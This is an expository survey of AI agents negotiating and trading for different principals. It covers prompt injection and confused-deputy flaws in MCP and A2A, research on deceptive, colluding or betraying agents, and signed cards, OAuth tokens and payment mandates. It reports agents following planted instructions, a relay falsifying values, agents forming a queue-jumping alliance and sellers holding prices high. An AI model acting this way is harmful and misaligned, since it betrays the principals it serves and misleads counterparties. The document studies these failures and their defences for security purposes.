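The Agent Card with instructions for other models to make Einstein their top recommendation was an attempt to give orders to strangers' agents. A message sent during a conversation can also contain such orders.

KQML and FIPA-ACL distinguished informing from requesting. A supplier's agent could send a retailer's agent an *inform*, which contained a claim to believe, or a *request*, which the retailer's agent could agree to or refuse. The receiving program used the label to choose which code to run, and it decided whether to act.

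A language model receives the retailer's instructions, the supplier's reply and the results of tool calls all as text, and it works out from the wording what to do next. Prompt injection is text from an outside source that the model treats as an instruction. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls the underlying weakness attribution confusion, meaning that an agent cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from those planted in the material it reads.

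Suppose the retailer has told its agent to order 50 boxes and pay on delivery. The supplier replies with a stock figure and some remarks about how it handles orders of this size. The agent treats these remarks as instructions and pays in advance. The supplier may have worded them to cause this, or may have pasted in standard text meant for human customers.

Planting an instruction differs from lying about stock. A lie works by changing what the retailer's agent believes, and a wary agent can discount it. Crawford and Sobel's receiver chooses whatever suits it best, but an agent that follows a planted instruction does not, so it can act against the retailer's interest even if it has no false beliefs about the goods. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) describes such an agent as "honest but vulnerable", meaning that it mistakes outside content for guidance without intending to violate its user's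 goals.

### The confused deputy

Security researchers call an agent in this position a confused deputy. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) defines it as a legitimate intermediary that someone leads to act beyond the original intent. The retailer's agent can spend the retailer's money and read its sales records, but the supplier cannot. If the supplier's text steers the agent, the supplier can use the agent's permissions.

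Logins and signatures don't expose this, because the payment does come from the retailer's agent. Spending limits may not expose it either. The retailer authorised its agent to pay suppliers, so a confused deputy can make a payment the retailer wouldn't have wanted while staying within every limit, unlike the supplier's agent that exceeded its limit of 20 boxes.

An MCP server can also be a confused deputy. The independent researcher Anas Mohiuddin Syed reported to five organisations that their servers contacted addresses supplied by an agent without checking where those addresses led. A server can often reach internal systems that outsiders cannot, so whoever steered the agent could choose which of those systems the server contacted. The organisations were Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.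 All five have fixed the flaw, according to *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026).

In May 2026 Syed had argued that the problem was structural, and predicted that teams that shared no code or owner would all produce it. The JPMorgan case fits this prediction well, because its developers did not inherit the flaw. They had adapted their component from an Amazon project that never fetched an address supplied by the caller. Only one of the component's two fetching tools checked addresses against an approved list. But five cases found by one researcher who was looking for them don't show how common the flaw is. Ratings of its severity also differ. Stanciuc rates Google's flaw high, at 8.0, while sec-certs' *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) lists it as medium. According to Syed, five US federal government MCP servers, including one for veterans' claims, still had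 open findings in October.

Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, traces such flaws to misplaced trust. The host application relies on the server to keep the effects of its tools within bounds, while the server assumes that its inputs come from an authorised host that has vetted them. But a language model produces those inputs, and anyone who can influence what the model reads can influence them. Syed concludes that servers must treat every input as untrusted, even from a known customer.

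### Trust passed from agent to agent

Delegation makes the confusion harder to spot. Suppose the retailer has a planning agent, which reads suppliers' messages, and a purchasing agent, which carries out the planner's orders. The purchasing agent has good reason to trust the planner, since they share a principal. If the planner takes an instruction from a supplier's message and passes it on, the purchasing agent receives it as an order from the planner, with no sign that it came from the supplier.

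*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) reports that all 12 models tested carried out malicious commands from a peer agent, including models that had resisted the same commands from a user. Leading models have changed a great deal since then, but the incentive to trust peers remains. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) describes a "Trust-Vulnerability Paradox", in which more trust between agents raises their task completion rate but also exposes more information than the task needs.

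The danger grows when the chain crosses between protocols. *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), another of Syed's papers, argues that the designers of MCP and A2A each assumed their protocol would operate alone. An agent might pick up a planted instruction through an MCP tool and then delegate work through A2A to a second agent, which inherits the first agent's trust and deals with outsiders on its behalf. Defences that cover only one protocol would miss the link between these steps.

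A2A does little to preserve the origin of a request. In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) turned version 1.0 of the A2A specification into a formal model with 37 states and 76 transitions, then searched it for harm an agent could do while obeying every rule. They found 11 weaknesses, all of which remain even if both sides switch on every optional safeguard. One is that each agent proves its identity only to the next agent in the chain, so an agent at the far end cannot verify whose request it is serving, and a dishonest intermediary can collect login credentials that others forward through it. Another is that the specification does not tie a conversation to the client that started it, so a different authenticated client could add its own material.

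The search relied partly on language models, and expert reviewers agreed with 73 per cent of what it flagged. Lotfi and colleagues reported the two weaknesses just described to A2A's maintainers, who are working with them on changes to the specification.

### A customer's assistant and a provider's agent

*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) is the experiment closest to the retailer's situation. An assistant with access to a user's emails, calendar and financial records plans a trip, a home purchase or an insurance package by talking to a provider's agent. The provider's agent offers real options but also tries to extract private details or get the assistant to do something the user would not want. Its requests sound like part of the task. The test includes 864 attacks, 611 aimed at private information and 253 at unwanted actions.

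The table gives results for five of the seven models on the travel tasks. Completion is the share of the plan's required parts that the assistant filled in during the privacy tests.

| Model | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Attacks on actions that succeeded | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 33% | 2% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% | 19% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 4% | 95% |
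| Grok 3 | 68% | 43% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 55% | 97% |

Gomaa and colleagues emphasise that the more capable models leaked more. The pattern is much weaker for unwanted actions. Claude Sonnet 4 completed nearly as much of the plan as GPT-5 but took far fewer unwanted actions, so an assistant can be useful without doing whatever the other side asks.

Most of the attacks on actions were attempts at upselling, in which the provider's agent steers the assistant towards more expensive options or extras. These attempts succeeded against GPT-5 between 48 and 66 per cent of the time, depending on the type of task. But any sales agent upsells. A supplier that suggests a service plan along with the 50 boxes is making an offer, and the buying agent is at fault if it accepts against the retailer's instructions. A filter for suspicious text cannot settle such cases, because the same sentence is harmless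 to a buyer who wants the plan.

Privacy raises a similar difficulty. An insurer needs to know roughly what a customer owns, but not every item. When Claude Sonnet 4 should have given only a summary, it disclosed the underlying details in 94 per cent of insurance attacks. It also disclosed 58 per cent of the details unrelated to insurance. The retailer's agent faces the same choice when a supplier asks about expected demand. It needs to order "50 boxes by Friday", but sharing the sales forecast behind that order would help the supplier set a higher price.

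The assistants could not check the provider's claims against another source, though real assistants might be able to. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier.

### From a misleading message to a bad outcome

An agent that accepts a hostile message may not act on it, or a later agent may catch the mistake. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) followed messages through whole tasks to see how often this happens. It compared A2A with the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), in which agents find and identify each other without a central authority, and the Bot Coordination Service (BCS), which routes everything through a central coordinator.

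The researchers wrote 975 tasks in healthcare, finance, logistics, research and travel, each with between 3 and 11 participants. Every task had a benign and a malicious version, which differed only in a single property that one participant controlled, such as its description of itself or the content of its replies. This participant had valid credentials and ordinary permissions. They ran every version with three models (MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra), for a total of 5,850 runs.

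In one finance task, a coordinator asks a service whether a batch of payments has been approved and passes the answer to a payment operator. A hostile service describes itself so that the coordinator will choose it. If the coordinator does, the attack has succeeded locally. It counts as having a consequence only if the operator then prepares the payments based only on the service's answer, rather than looking for evidence of the approval and holding them.

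The group of tests most relevant to this section checks whether outside content gains authority it should not have, for instance by serving as an approval or triggering an action. The ranges cover the three models.

| Protocol | Attacks that succeeded locally | Local successes that changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | 98–100% | 89–92% |
| ANP | 89–97% | 7–19% |
| BCS | 79–100% | 48–99% |

Hostile content nearly always got in, but under ANP it seldom did harm. Later agents reinterpreted it, asked for evidence or wrote their own scripts to check it. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because ANP verifies who sent a result without giving the result any authority. That explanation is not very convincing, since they say the same of A2A's signatures. The difference between the protocols may be due more to how Liu and colleagues connected each one to the agents.

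Attacks that redirected a message or a task showed the opposite pattern. Under ANP and BCS, they succeeded locally in only 48 to 67 per cent of cases, but at least 93 per cent of those successes changed the outcome. An agent that never receives a task cannot question it the way it could question a doubtful claim.

The consequences were simulated decisions and records, not real losses. The same language model that played the agents also judged the less clear-cut outcomes, so it may have missed the same problems they did.

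Liu and colleagues also tested whether an investigator could name the responsible agent afterwards. They gave a model each protocol's normal logs and scored its answers on a scale that penalises both missed culprits and false accusations. The score averaged 30 per cent across the protocols and was only 20 per cent for A2A. The A2A logs recorded what the agents had advertised and exchanged, but not why one agent was chosen or which agent first relied on its answer. Adding those links raised the A2A score to 100 per cent and the average to 96. A retailer that wants to know whether its own agent made a mistake or a supplier misled it should therefore log which message prompted each action.

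### What the defences cost

The most direct remedy is to restore the separation between data and instructions. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* proposes that every action should trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. But an agent must often follow outside text, such as a supplier's directions for booking a delivery slot. The proposal therefore lets the user delegate to a source within a set scope, though someone then has to decide the scope for each supplier.

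Liu and colleagues built a "Guard" that works along these lines. It checks what each message may be used for and carries the restriction along when agents pass the message on, so an agent can read a reported approval without being able to release a payment on the strength of it. They tried it on the finance tasks with MiniMax-M3:

| Average over three protocols | Without the Guard | With the Guard |
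|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded locally | 86.1% | 53.8% |
| Local successes that changed the outcome | 65.5% | 31.2% |
| Task pairs completed | 99.8% | 95.1% |

The completion rate fell most, to 76.7 per cent, in the BCS tests involving false claims about capabilities. A task counted as completed if both versions reached a result, right or wrong, so these figures may understate how much the Guard hinders honest users. The study did not measure delay or expense.

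Limiting permissions reduces the damage when separation fails. Syed advises companies to give servers only the permissions they need, and to restrict what a server can do if it handles outside content. Hylak (2026), in *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, describes a Meta support assistant that would send a password reset for any account to an address the requester chose. If the software had determined the account itself, the requester could not have persuaded the assistant to send a reset for someone else's account.

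Restricting an agent's permissions makes it less useful, because an agent that cannot pay cannot close a deal. Permissions also control conversation imprecisely. In Hylak's example, a roommate's agent may reasonably ask whether someone has bought dish soap, but not what their most embarrassing purchase was, and answering either question requires the same access to past orders. The retailer's agent likewise needs its sales records to decide how much to order, and could disclose them to a supplier while discussing the order.

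The remaining option is for the agent to ask its principal before any step that matters. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tests shopping assistants that can ask a simulated user questions and must confirm an order separately before it becomes binding. An agent that asks before every step can succeed at every task, but it interrupts the user several times per task. Hylak expects real users to tire of such requests and switch them off. A retailer could instead require approval only for sums above a set limit, new suppliers, or changes in payment terms. A signed record of those rules would also let others check them.

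Approval also depends on what the person sees. If the agent repeats the supplier's account of the deal, its summary may present advance payment as routine, and a busy manager may approve it. The approval request should therefore take the amount, payee and payment terms from the order itself and show them beside the retailer's original instructions.

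## Experiments with agents that bargain and trade for different principals, 2025 to 2026

An agent can make a bad deal even if it never mistakes a supplier's messages for instructions. The supplier's agent may misreport its stock, bargain harder or answer faster than its rivals. Since 2025, researchers have had language models trade with one another to find out how often this happens. The messages in these experiments usually arrive intact and both sides understand them, so the losses come mainly from conflicting goals and poor decisions.

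### A relay that keeps the better option

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent, the relay, that passes information to a partner. The agents explore a grid whose cells are worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 points. Each round, a coordinator chooses four cells and sends the list to the relay, which can see the whole map. The relay tells its partner what each cell is worth. The partner, which has no map, picks a cell, and the relay then picks one of the others.

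Both agents have instructions to maximise the team's total score and, as long as that doesn't suffer, their own. One round went like this:

| True value | Value the relay reported | Who took the cell |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | The relay |
| 1 | 2 | The partner |
| 0 | 0 | Nobody |
| −1 | −1 | Nobody |

The team scored 3 points. It would probably have scored 3 with honest reports too, but the partner would have taken the cell worth 2 and left the relay with 1. The false report gained the relay a point without lowering the team's score, which its instructions rewarded.

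Huang and colleagues ran eight trials of four rounds each. Of the 128 values the relay reported, 72 (56 per cent) were false, and the share in each trial ranged from 37.5 to 75 per cent. The relay most often changed a 2 to a 1 or a 1 to a 2. A partner would have trouble noticing such small changes even if it later saw a few of the cells itself.

A KQML broker was in the same position as this relay, since it forwarded answers that the buyer could not trace. If the coordinator signed its list of values and the relay had to forward the signed copy, the partner could detect any change. This works because the relay was altering someone else's message. It would not catch a supplier that misreports what is in its own warehouse, because there is no honest original to compare with its report.

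### Buyers and sellers in a simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a larger market at Microsoft, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent looks for a restaurant or contractor that offers particular items and amenities, such as a certain dish and outdoor seating. It searches, asks questions, receives offers and pays. An order is worth twice the average price of the items to the customer if it meets every requirement, and nothing otherwise. If the items cost $10 on average, a suitable order at $9 leaves the customer $11 better off, while an unsuitable one at the same price leaves them $9 worse off.

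When the search returned the three best matches, agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. They found out prices and amenities missing from the listings by talking to the businesses' agents. With an ordinary text search, however, increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

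The researchers also let some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, including fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants and planted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of it. Planted instructions often diverted every payment made by agents running on GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. Fake awards and reviews also swayed the two smaller models. Gemini 2.5 Flash ignored the sales tactics but was somewhat vulnerable to the most aggressive instructions.

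Even without deception, every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time and seldom choosing the third. In its most balanced result, GPT-4.1 took the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13 per cent. The stronger models picked businesses about equally often from each position in the search results, so this bias differs from a preference for whatever tops a list.

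Taking the first of several equally good offers does no harm in a single purchase, but if buyers' agents do this routinely, a supplier gains more from a faster server than from a lower price, and an honest supplier that checks its warehouse before answering loses the order. A protocol could help by setting a closing time for bids, as Smith's contract net did. A buyer could adopt such a rule without any supplier's cooperation, but Bansal and colleagues did not test one.

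### What a stronger agent is worth

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the list price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, across 50 products and five buyer budgets.

To estimate what a weaker agent costs its owner, the researchers compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing of models they studied. When DeepSeek-R1 negotiated with a copy of itself, the price averaged 6 per cent below list. When GPT-3.5 or one of two small Qwen models bought from DeepSeek-R1, it paid 1 to 2 per cent more than DeepSeek-R1 had. When one of them sold to DeepSeek-R1, it received 7 to 14 per cent less. The average price in these deals was about $1.4 million, so the percentages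 mostly reflect the most expensive items and may not apply to cheaper goods.

Some of the weaker buyers' losses came from revealing their budgets. They had been instructed not to do this unless necessary, but many did when the seller asked. If the budget was above the list price, the seller could ask for more than the list price, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and the Qwen models sometimes paid it. Buyers with large budgets also haggled less. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. A retailer that tells its agent "spend up to $5,000" is setting a limit, but the agent may treat any price below $5,000 as good enough. Qwen2.5-7B agreed to prices above its budget in 12 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

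Huang and colleagues studied the same problem from the seller's side by varying how much a supplier's agent knew about the purchaser. In one set of negotiations, the goods cost the supplier 70 and the purchaser would pay up to 150. A supplier that knew this ceiling captured up to 68 per cent of the available gain, a price of about 124. When the supplier knew only that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no alternative, almost no negotiations ended in a deal, although any price between 70 and 150 would have benefited both sides. In another set, with a cost of 40 and a ceiling of 120, a supplier that knew the ceiling captured up to 56 per cent. The failed deals suggest that a better-informed seller can lose a deal by demanding too much, but they may have been due to chance, since each version had only three runs.

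### Instructions against model strength

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people to write prompts for a negotiating agent. They then had the agents face each other in about 120,000 negotiations over a lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so no entrant could win by having a better model.

Agents instructed to be warm reached more deals than colder agents but gained less from the deals they made. In the lease and job negotiations, the extra deals more than made up for this. Agents instructed to be dominant gained more for themselves from the deals they made, but the two sides together gained less.

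The entry that captured the most value used prompt injection to make its opponents reveal their positions, then pressed them with questions such as "how am I supposed to do that?" Its opponents rated it among the worst 4 per cent of agents to deal with. The best all-round entry worked out its priorities, its walk-away price and the other side's likely needs before each negotiation, and guarded these notes from opponents. It reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations, and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value kept and the 97th for opponent satisfaction.

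Language models produced those satisfaction scores, although the scores correlated moderately with people's ratings in a companion study. More importantly, agents met only once. A retailer that felt cheated could take its next order elsewhere, but in the competition a dissatisfied opponent only lost the winner ranking points. The contest may therefore understate how much an agent loses by exploiting a trading partner.

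### Real snowboards and ping-pong balls

The largest weakness of these simulations is that nobody owns the goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market for real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to sell or buy, and each received a budget of $100. Agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting the employees they represented. In the run whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods, including a snowboard identical to one its recipient already owned.

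Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

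The people with the weaker agent hardly noticed their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, employees rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 employees who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could be due to chance. A retailer with a weak agent may likewise see nothing wrong in its transcripts, because each deal looks reasonable without a better one to compare it with.

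Asking an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices in this market. Careful preparation may help a negotiating agent even if a request to "lowball at first" does not, which could explain why this result seems to conflict with those of the negotiation competition. Entrants there had five days to test and refine their prompts, while the employees gave a few preferences in an interview of less than 10 minutes. The buyers and sellers in this market were also colleagues who would meet to hand over the goods, so the results are weak evidence of how agents would bargain for a supplier that expects never to see the buyer again.

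### Changing the incentive while keeping the channel

If communication repairs misunderstandings but not conflicts, changing only the agents' interests should change how much their messages convey. *Truthful AI Advisors* tests this with Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk game. Eight language models played the sender, like the supplier that wanted a larger order than its forecast justified. The researchers varied the bias, *b*, and collected 39,569 messages. They scored how much of the true figure each set of messages revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything:

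| Bias *b* | Most messages the theory allows | Information in the theory's best case | Information the models conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

(The averages exclude Llama 3.3 70B, which too often broke the required message format.)

The models conveyed less information as the conflict of interest grew, as the theory predicts, but still far more than a self-interested sender would in equilibrium, and about 4.5 times as much at the largest bias. People in laboratory versions of the game also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts, though not necessarily for the same reasons.

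The models typically reported the true number plus *b*, the supplier's bias, so they were not honest. If the supplier's forecast were 0.40 of a lorryload and its bias 0.12, a model would say 0.52. A retailer that knew the bias could subtract it and recover the forecast exactly, while one that believed the message would order just what the supplier wanted. Whether the false report does any harm therefore depends on what the retailer knows.

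The receiver in the experiment had learned how each sender's messages related to the truth, so a sender gained nothing by exaggerating and did worse by being vague. With a bias of 0.12, the sender's average loss is 0.014 if it reveals the forecast and about 0.050 if it uses the theory's two ranges. The models therefore chose the strategy with the smaller loss, and the experiment cannot show what they would do if being vague gave them the smaller loss. They also sent each message separately, so they could not respond to the receiver's correction by exaggerating more, as Crawford and Sobel's sender would.

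Four reasoning models could be strategic when the prompt stated how many ranges the equilibrium had. They then gave the correct range in 20 to 99 per cent of messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four almost never did. Without that hint, none of the eight used the ranges, and telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

A small experiment by Huang and colleagues also changed an incentive without changing the messages. Three agents needed a total of 30 hours on a shared processor, but only 20 were available at a low price. An agent that finished part of its job could move another agent to the front of the queue. When this favour was free, two agents tended to swap favours until they had used all the cheap hours, and the third could not finish. One agent's notes described its favour as "Creating an ally". When each favour cost $80, the alliance lasted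 only until the agent that had started it finished its own job. A clearer message format would not have given the agents a reason to change their behaviour.

Messages can also harm people outside the conversation. In another test, by Huang and colleagues, three sellers with a cost of 10 each posted a price and a short public message in each of ten rounds. Buyers always chose the lowest price, so competition should have pushed prices close to 10. With a basic prompt, prices instead rose or stayed high in one run out of five. This happened in no runs with advice to value long-term returns, but in three out of five after adding a patient, long-term personality. None of the prompts mentioned collusion. The test had no version without messages, so the results don't show that talking caused the high prices, but sellers that want to avoid a price war need to coordinate, and talking could let them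 do so.

A full test would have agents play one game with shared interests, such as choosing the same loading bay, and one with opposed interests, each with and without messages. None of the studies described here did this. *Truthful AI Advisors* provides part of the evidence, showing that messages conveyed almost all the information when interests agreed and that today's models can still convey information when interests conflict. However, a buyer would be unwise to assume that a supplier's agent always exaggerates by the same amount.

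### Bad faith and late betrayal

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for companies whose agents deal with other companies' agents. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, prepared it for the Australian government in August 2026. The framework treats misunderstanding and deception as separate problems. For misunderstandings, such as two agents reading "deadline" differently, it recommends shared definitions, common message formats and joint tests. For deceptive bargaining, its remedies include human approval of large commitments, agreed rules of conduct, cancellation periods, reputation records and promises that software can enforce.

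The framework attributes much deceptive bargaining to the gap between what a principal specifies and what its agent does. A supplier may sincerely agree to deal fairly, then tell its agent to get the best price it can. If the agent exaggerates the stock to get that price, it deceives the buyer even though nobody at the supplier chose to do so. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent also faces no real consequences for breaking standards of conduct, unlike an employee, who could be fired. A supplier's reputation is therefore weaker evidence of how its agent will behave than of how its staff will.

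The tactic listed as "cheap talk" is misrepresenting one's position to get an agreement, although in economics cheap talk can also be true. In "last-mile betrayal", an agent builds trust over many dealings and defects when the stakes are highest. Suppose a supplier earns $100 on each of ten small orders from a retailer and delivers them all on time. Because of those deliveries, the retailer pays $20,000 in advance for its Christmas stock, and the supplier sends nothing.

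The experiments in this section are poorly suited to detecting this tactic. Most consist of single deals, and the market built by Bansal and colleagues did not let agents learn from earlier purchases. An agent that passed all of them could still behave differently in a long relationship with a large final payment. Testing for that would require sequences of deals with rising stakes, preferably without telling the agent when the sequence will end.

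Reid and colleagues also distinguish what an agent can do from what it tends to do in use. The reasoning models in the cheap-talk experiment had an ability that they didn't use unprompted. A company can measure both ability and tendency in its own agents, but it can't inspect another party's agent, and a simulated supplier may be more honest than the real one. The company could ask the supplier to join a shared test, but the supplier might enter a better-behaved agent than the one it uses in the market.

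### Lies and mistakes in a transcript

The relay experiment counted any reported value that differed from the map as false, whether or not the change helped the relay. The frequent changes between 1 and 2 suggest a strategy, but all eight trials gave the relay the same reason to lie, so nobody knows how many values it would have got wrong if its own score hadn't mattered.

Some false statements have no apparent purpose. In Anthropic's market, an agent arranging a day out with someone's dog apologised for a slow reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person chatting online. The excuse gained the agent's principal nothing, but the same habit could lead an agent to invent a stock figure, which would look just like a lie to a buyer reading the transcript.

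An agent's written reasoning can help, as with the note about creating an ally. But Reid and colleagues warn that training a model to be more capable can make its reasoning harder to read. A buyer also won't usually see the reasoning of a supplier's agent.

Comparing behaviour with and without a motive is more reliable. In the cheap-talk experiment, every model reported the exact number when the bias was zero, so the exaggerations that appeared with a positive bias were a response to the payoffs, not bad arithmetic. This doesn't establish what a supplier's agent would do in business, because the prompts spelled out the payoffs and made the sender's incentive obvious.

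Comparisons between models need similar care, since one model may get easier deals than another. *Project Deal* accounted for this by comparing sales of the same item. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) runs a tournament in which nine language models play carriers and shippers. It places each model in the same market as three fixed rivals, so all four face the same conditions on a given day.

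New models also come out faster than researchers can test them. The negotiation competition used only GPT-4o-mini, and even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, among the newest models in the cheap-talk experiment, are behind the leading models of late 2026. Newer models may reveal their budgets less often and wait for more offers. They may also bargain harder against weaker opponents, so the gap between two agents could persist even as both improve.

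When a supplier's stock figures are too high, a retailer can also check its own records for signs of a motive by comparing the figures the supplier gave while competing for an order with those it gave when no order was at stake. An out-of-date database should inflate both by about the same amount.

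## Proving identity and authority, 2025 to 2026

Cryptography can show who sent a message, whether anyone has changed it since, and what the sender's principal allowed. It works between rivals, whatever their motives, because nobody can forge a valid signature without the signer's private key. A2A uses signatures for Agent Cards, MCP and A2A use access tokens for logins, and a newer payment protocol uses signed mandates for purchases.

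### Signing an Agent Card

An Agent Card is just a file, and someone might alter it or put another in its place. AG2, a toolkit for building agents, warns that an attacker could then send a buyer's requests to a different address, remove a login requirement or add skills the agent doesn't have. A2A 1.0 lets a supplier sign its card so that buyers can detect such changes:

1. The supplier puts the card into a standard form. Two JSON files can have the same content but different spacing or a different order of fields, so A2A uses a published rule that fixes both. The signature itself is not part of the text to be signed.
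2. The supplier signs this text with its private key.
3. It adds the signature to the card, along with the name of the key and, usually, the address of a list of its public keys.
4. The retailer's agent downloads the card, removes the signature and puts the rest into the same standard form.
5. It fetches the public key with that name and checks that the signature matches the text.
6. It decides whether the key belongs to a signer it accepts.

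The Agentic AI Foundation notes that A2A's software kits include functions for signing and checking, so developers don't have to write the first five steps themselves. The last step is harder because an impostor could publish a card under the supplier's name, sign it with its own key and add the address of its own key list, and the signature would match. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* therefore advises buyers to have a policy on which signers to accept, where to get their keys and what to do when a signer withdraws a key. The retailer might accept only keys from a website it already knows to be the supplier's.

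A valid signature proves that someone with a particular private key signed this exact card. If the retailer has good reason to link that key to the supplier, it also knows that the card came from the supplier or from someone who has obtained its key. As with KQML's signed advertisements, the signature does not show that the card's claims are true, and a card signed before a depot closed would still pass the check.

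Signatures are also optional on a card, according to specification.website. A2A recommends that clients verify a signature if there is one, but a forger can delete it, so a buyer that accepts unsigned cards gains little protection from checking the signed ones. Authentication has a similar gap. An agent must authenticate every request in the way its card declares, according to AI Era's *A2A Protocol*, but specification.website lists login requirements as optional too, so a card need not declare any login method.

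The security scheme that researchers proposed for KQML in 1995 was more ambitious than A2A's in one respect, because it covered every message, including a promise to deliver by Friday. A2A instead sends messages over an encrypted web connection. The retailer's agent can confirm that it is connected to the supplier's website, but the retailer gets no signed promise to show a court. But companies can use A2A now, with website certificates that already link keys to names.

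### Permission to act for someone else

A signature on a card identifies the supplier's agent to the retailer. The supplier also needs to know that the retailer's agent may place orders. Both MCP and A2A can use OAuth, a widely used system that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over a password. The retailer's purchasing manager logs in to the supplier's website and approves the agent's access. The login service then gives the agent a token, which the agent attaches to its requests. The token might contain:

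```
Issuer:     supplier's login service
User:       retailer's purchasing manager
Audience:   supplier's ordering server
Scope:      read stock, place orders
Expires:    Monday, 18:00
```

The audience is the server that may accept the token. Without this restriction, a dishonest supplier that received the token could present it to another company and act there as the retailer's manager. MCP's authorisation rules, which are optional, require a server to reject tokens meant for anyone else and forbid it to pass on a client's token. A2A lets each card name OAuth or another login method, and leaves such details to the companies involved.

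Suppose the supplier's agent now books a lorry through a carrier's agent. It cannot forward the manager's token, because the carrier is not the token's audience. Forwarding it would also be dangerous, since the carrier could then place orders with the supplier in the manager's name. The supplier's agent therefore uses a separate token that the carrier has issued to the supplier:

| Hand-off | Whose permission the token shows | What the receiver cannot see |
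|---|---|---|
| Retailer's agent to supplier's agent | The retailer's manager | Instructions the manager gave the agent privately |
| Supplier's agent to carrier's agent | The supplier | Whether the retailer asked for this delivery, and on what terms |

If the manager had approved only standard delivery and the supplier's agent booked an express lorry at the retailer's expense, the carrier would see a valid request from the supplier. The restriction that stops companies from misusing each other's tokens also hides where the request began. Lotfi and colleagues found this weakness in A2A, where each agent proves its identity only to the next agent.

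An OAuth extension called token exchange partly solves this problem. The supplier's agent can trade the manager's token for a new one that names both the manager and the agent now acting for her. However, the carrier's login service must trust the service that issued the first token, and companies that have never dealt with each other haven't set up that trust. The new token can also list earlier agents in the chain, but the carrier must not consider them when deciding whether to grant access.

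Tokens are usually too coarse to specify the terms of a purchase. Permission to "place orders" covers an order for 50 boxes at $18 each, but also one for 500 at $40. A mandate, which is a signed record of what a principal has authorised, can be much more specific.

### Who signs a payment mandate

Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reported support from more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, and described three mandates covering the buyer's intent, the basket and the payment. The current version, set out in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy these goods, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for them.

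AP2 treats a shopping agent that runs on a language model as a potential attacker, because the model may make mistakes or follow planted instructions. Ordinary code must therefore carry out all the checks and run the screen on which the user approves a mandate. If the retailer's manager is available to approve the order, the steps are:

1. The supplier signs the checkout, a record of the goods and prices, and sends it to the retailer's agent.
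2. The agent drafts the two mandates. Both contain a hash, or fingerprint, of the signed checkout.
3. The approval screen shows the manager the order and the payment, and she signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, the company that holds the retailer's payment details. The provider checks the mandate and returns a credential for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the credential and the Checkout Mandate to the supplier. The supplier checks that the hash matches the checkout it signed, then asks its payment processor to take the money. The processor checks that the credential covers this checkout.
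6. The supplier issues a receipt for the order, and the processor issues a signed receipt for the payment. Each receipt contains a hash of the mandate it answers.

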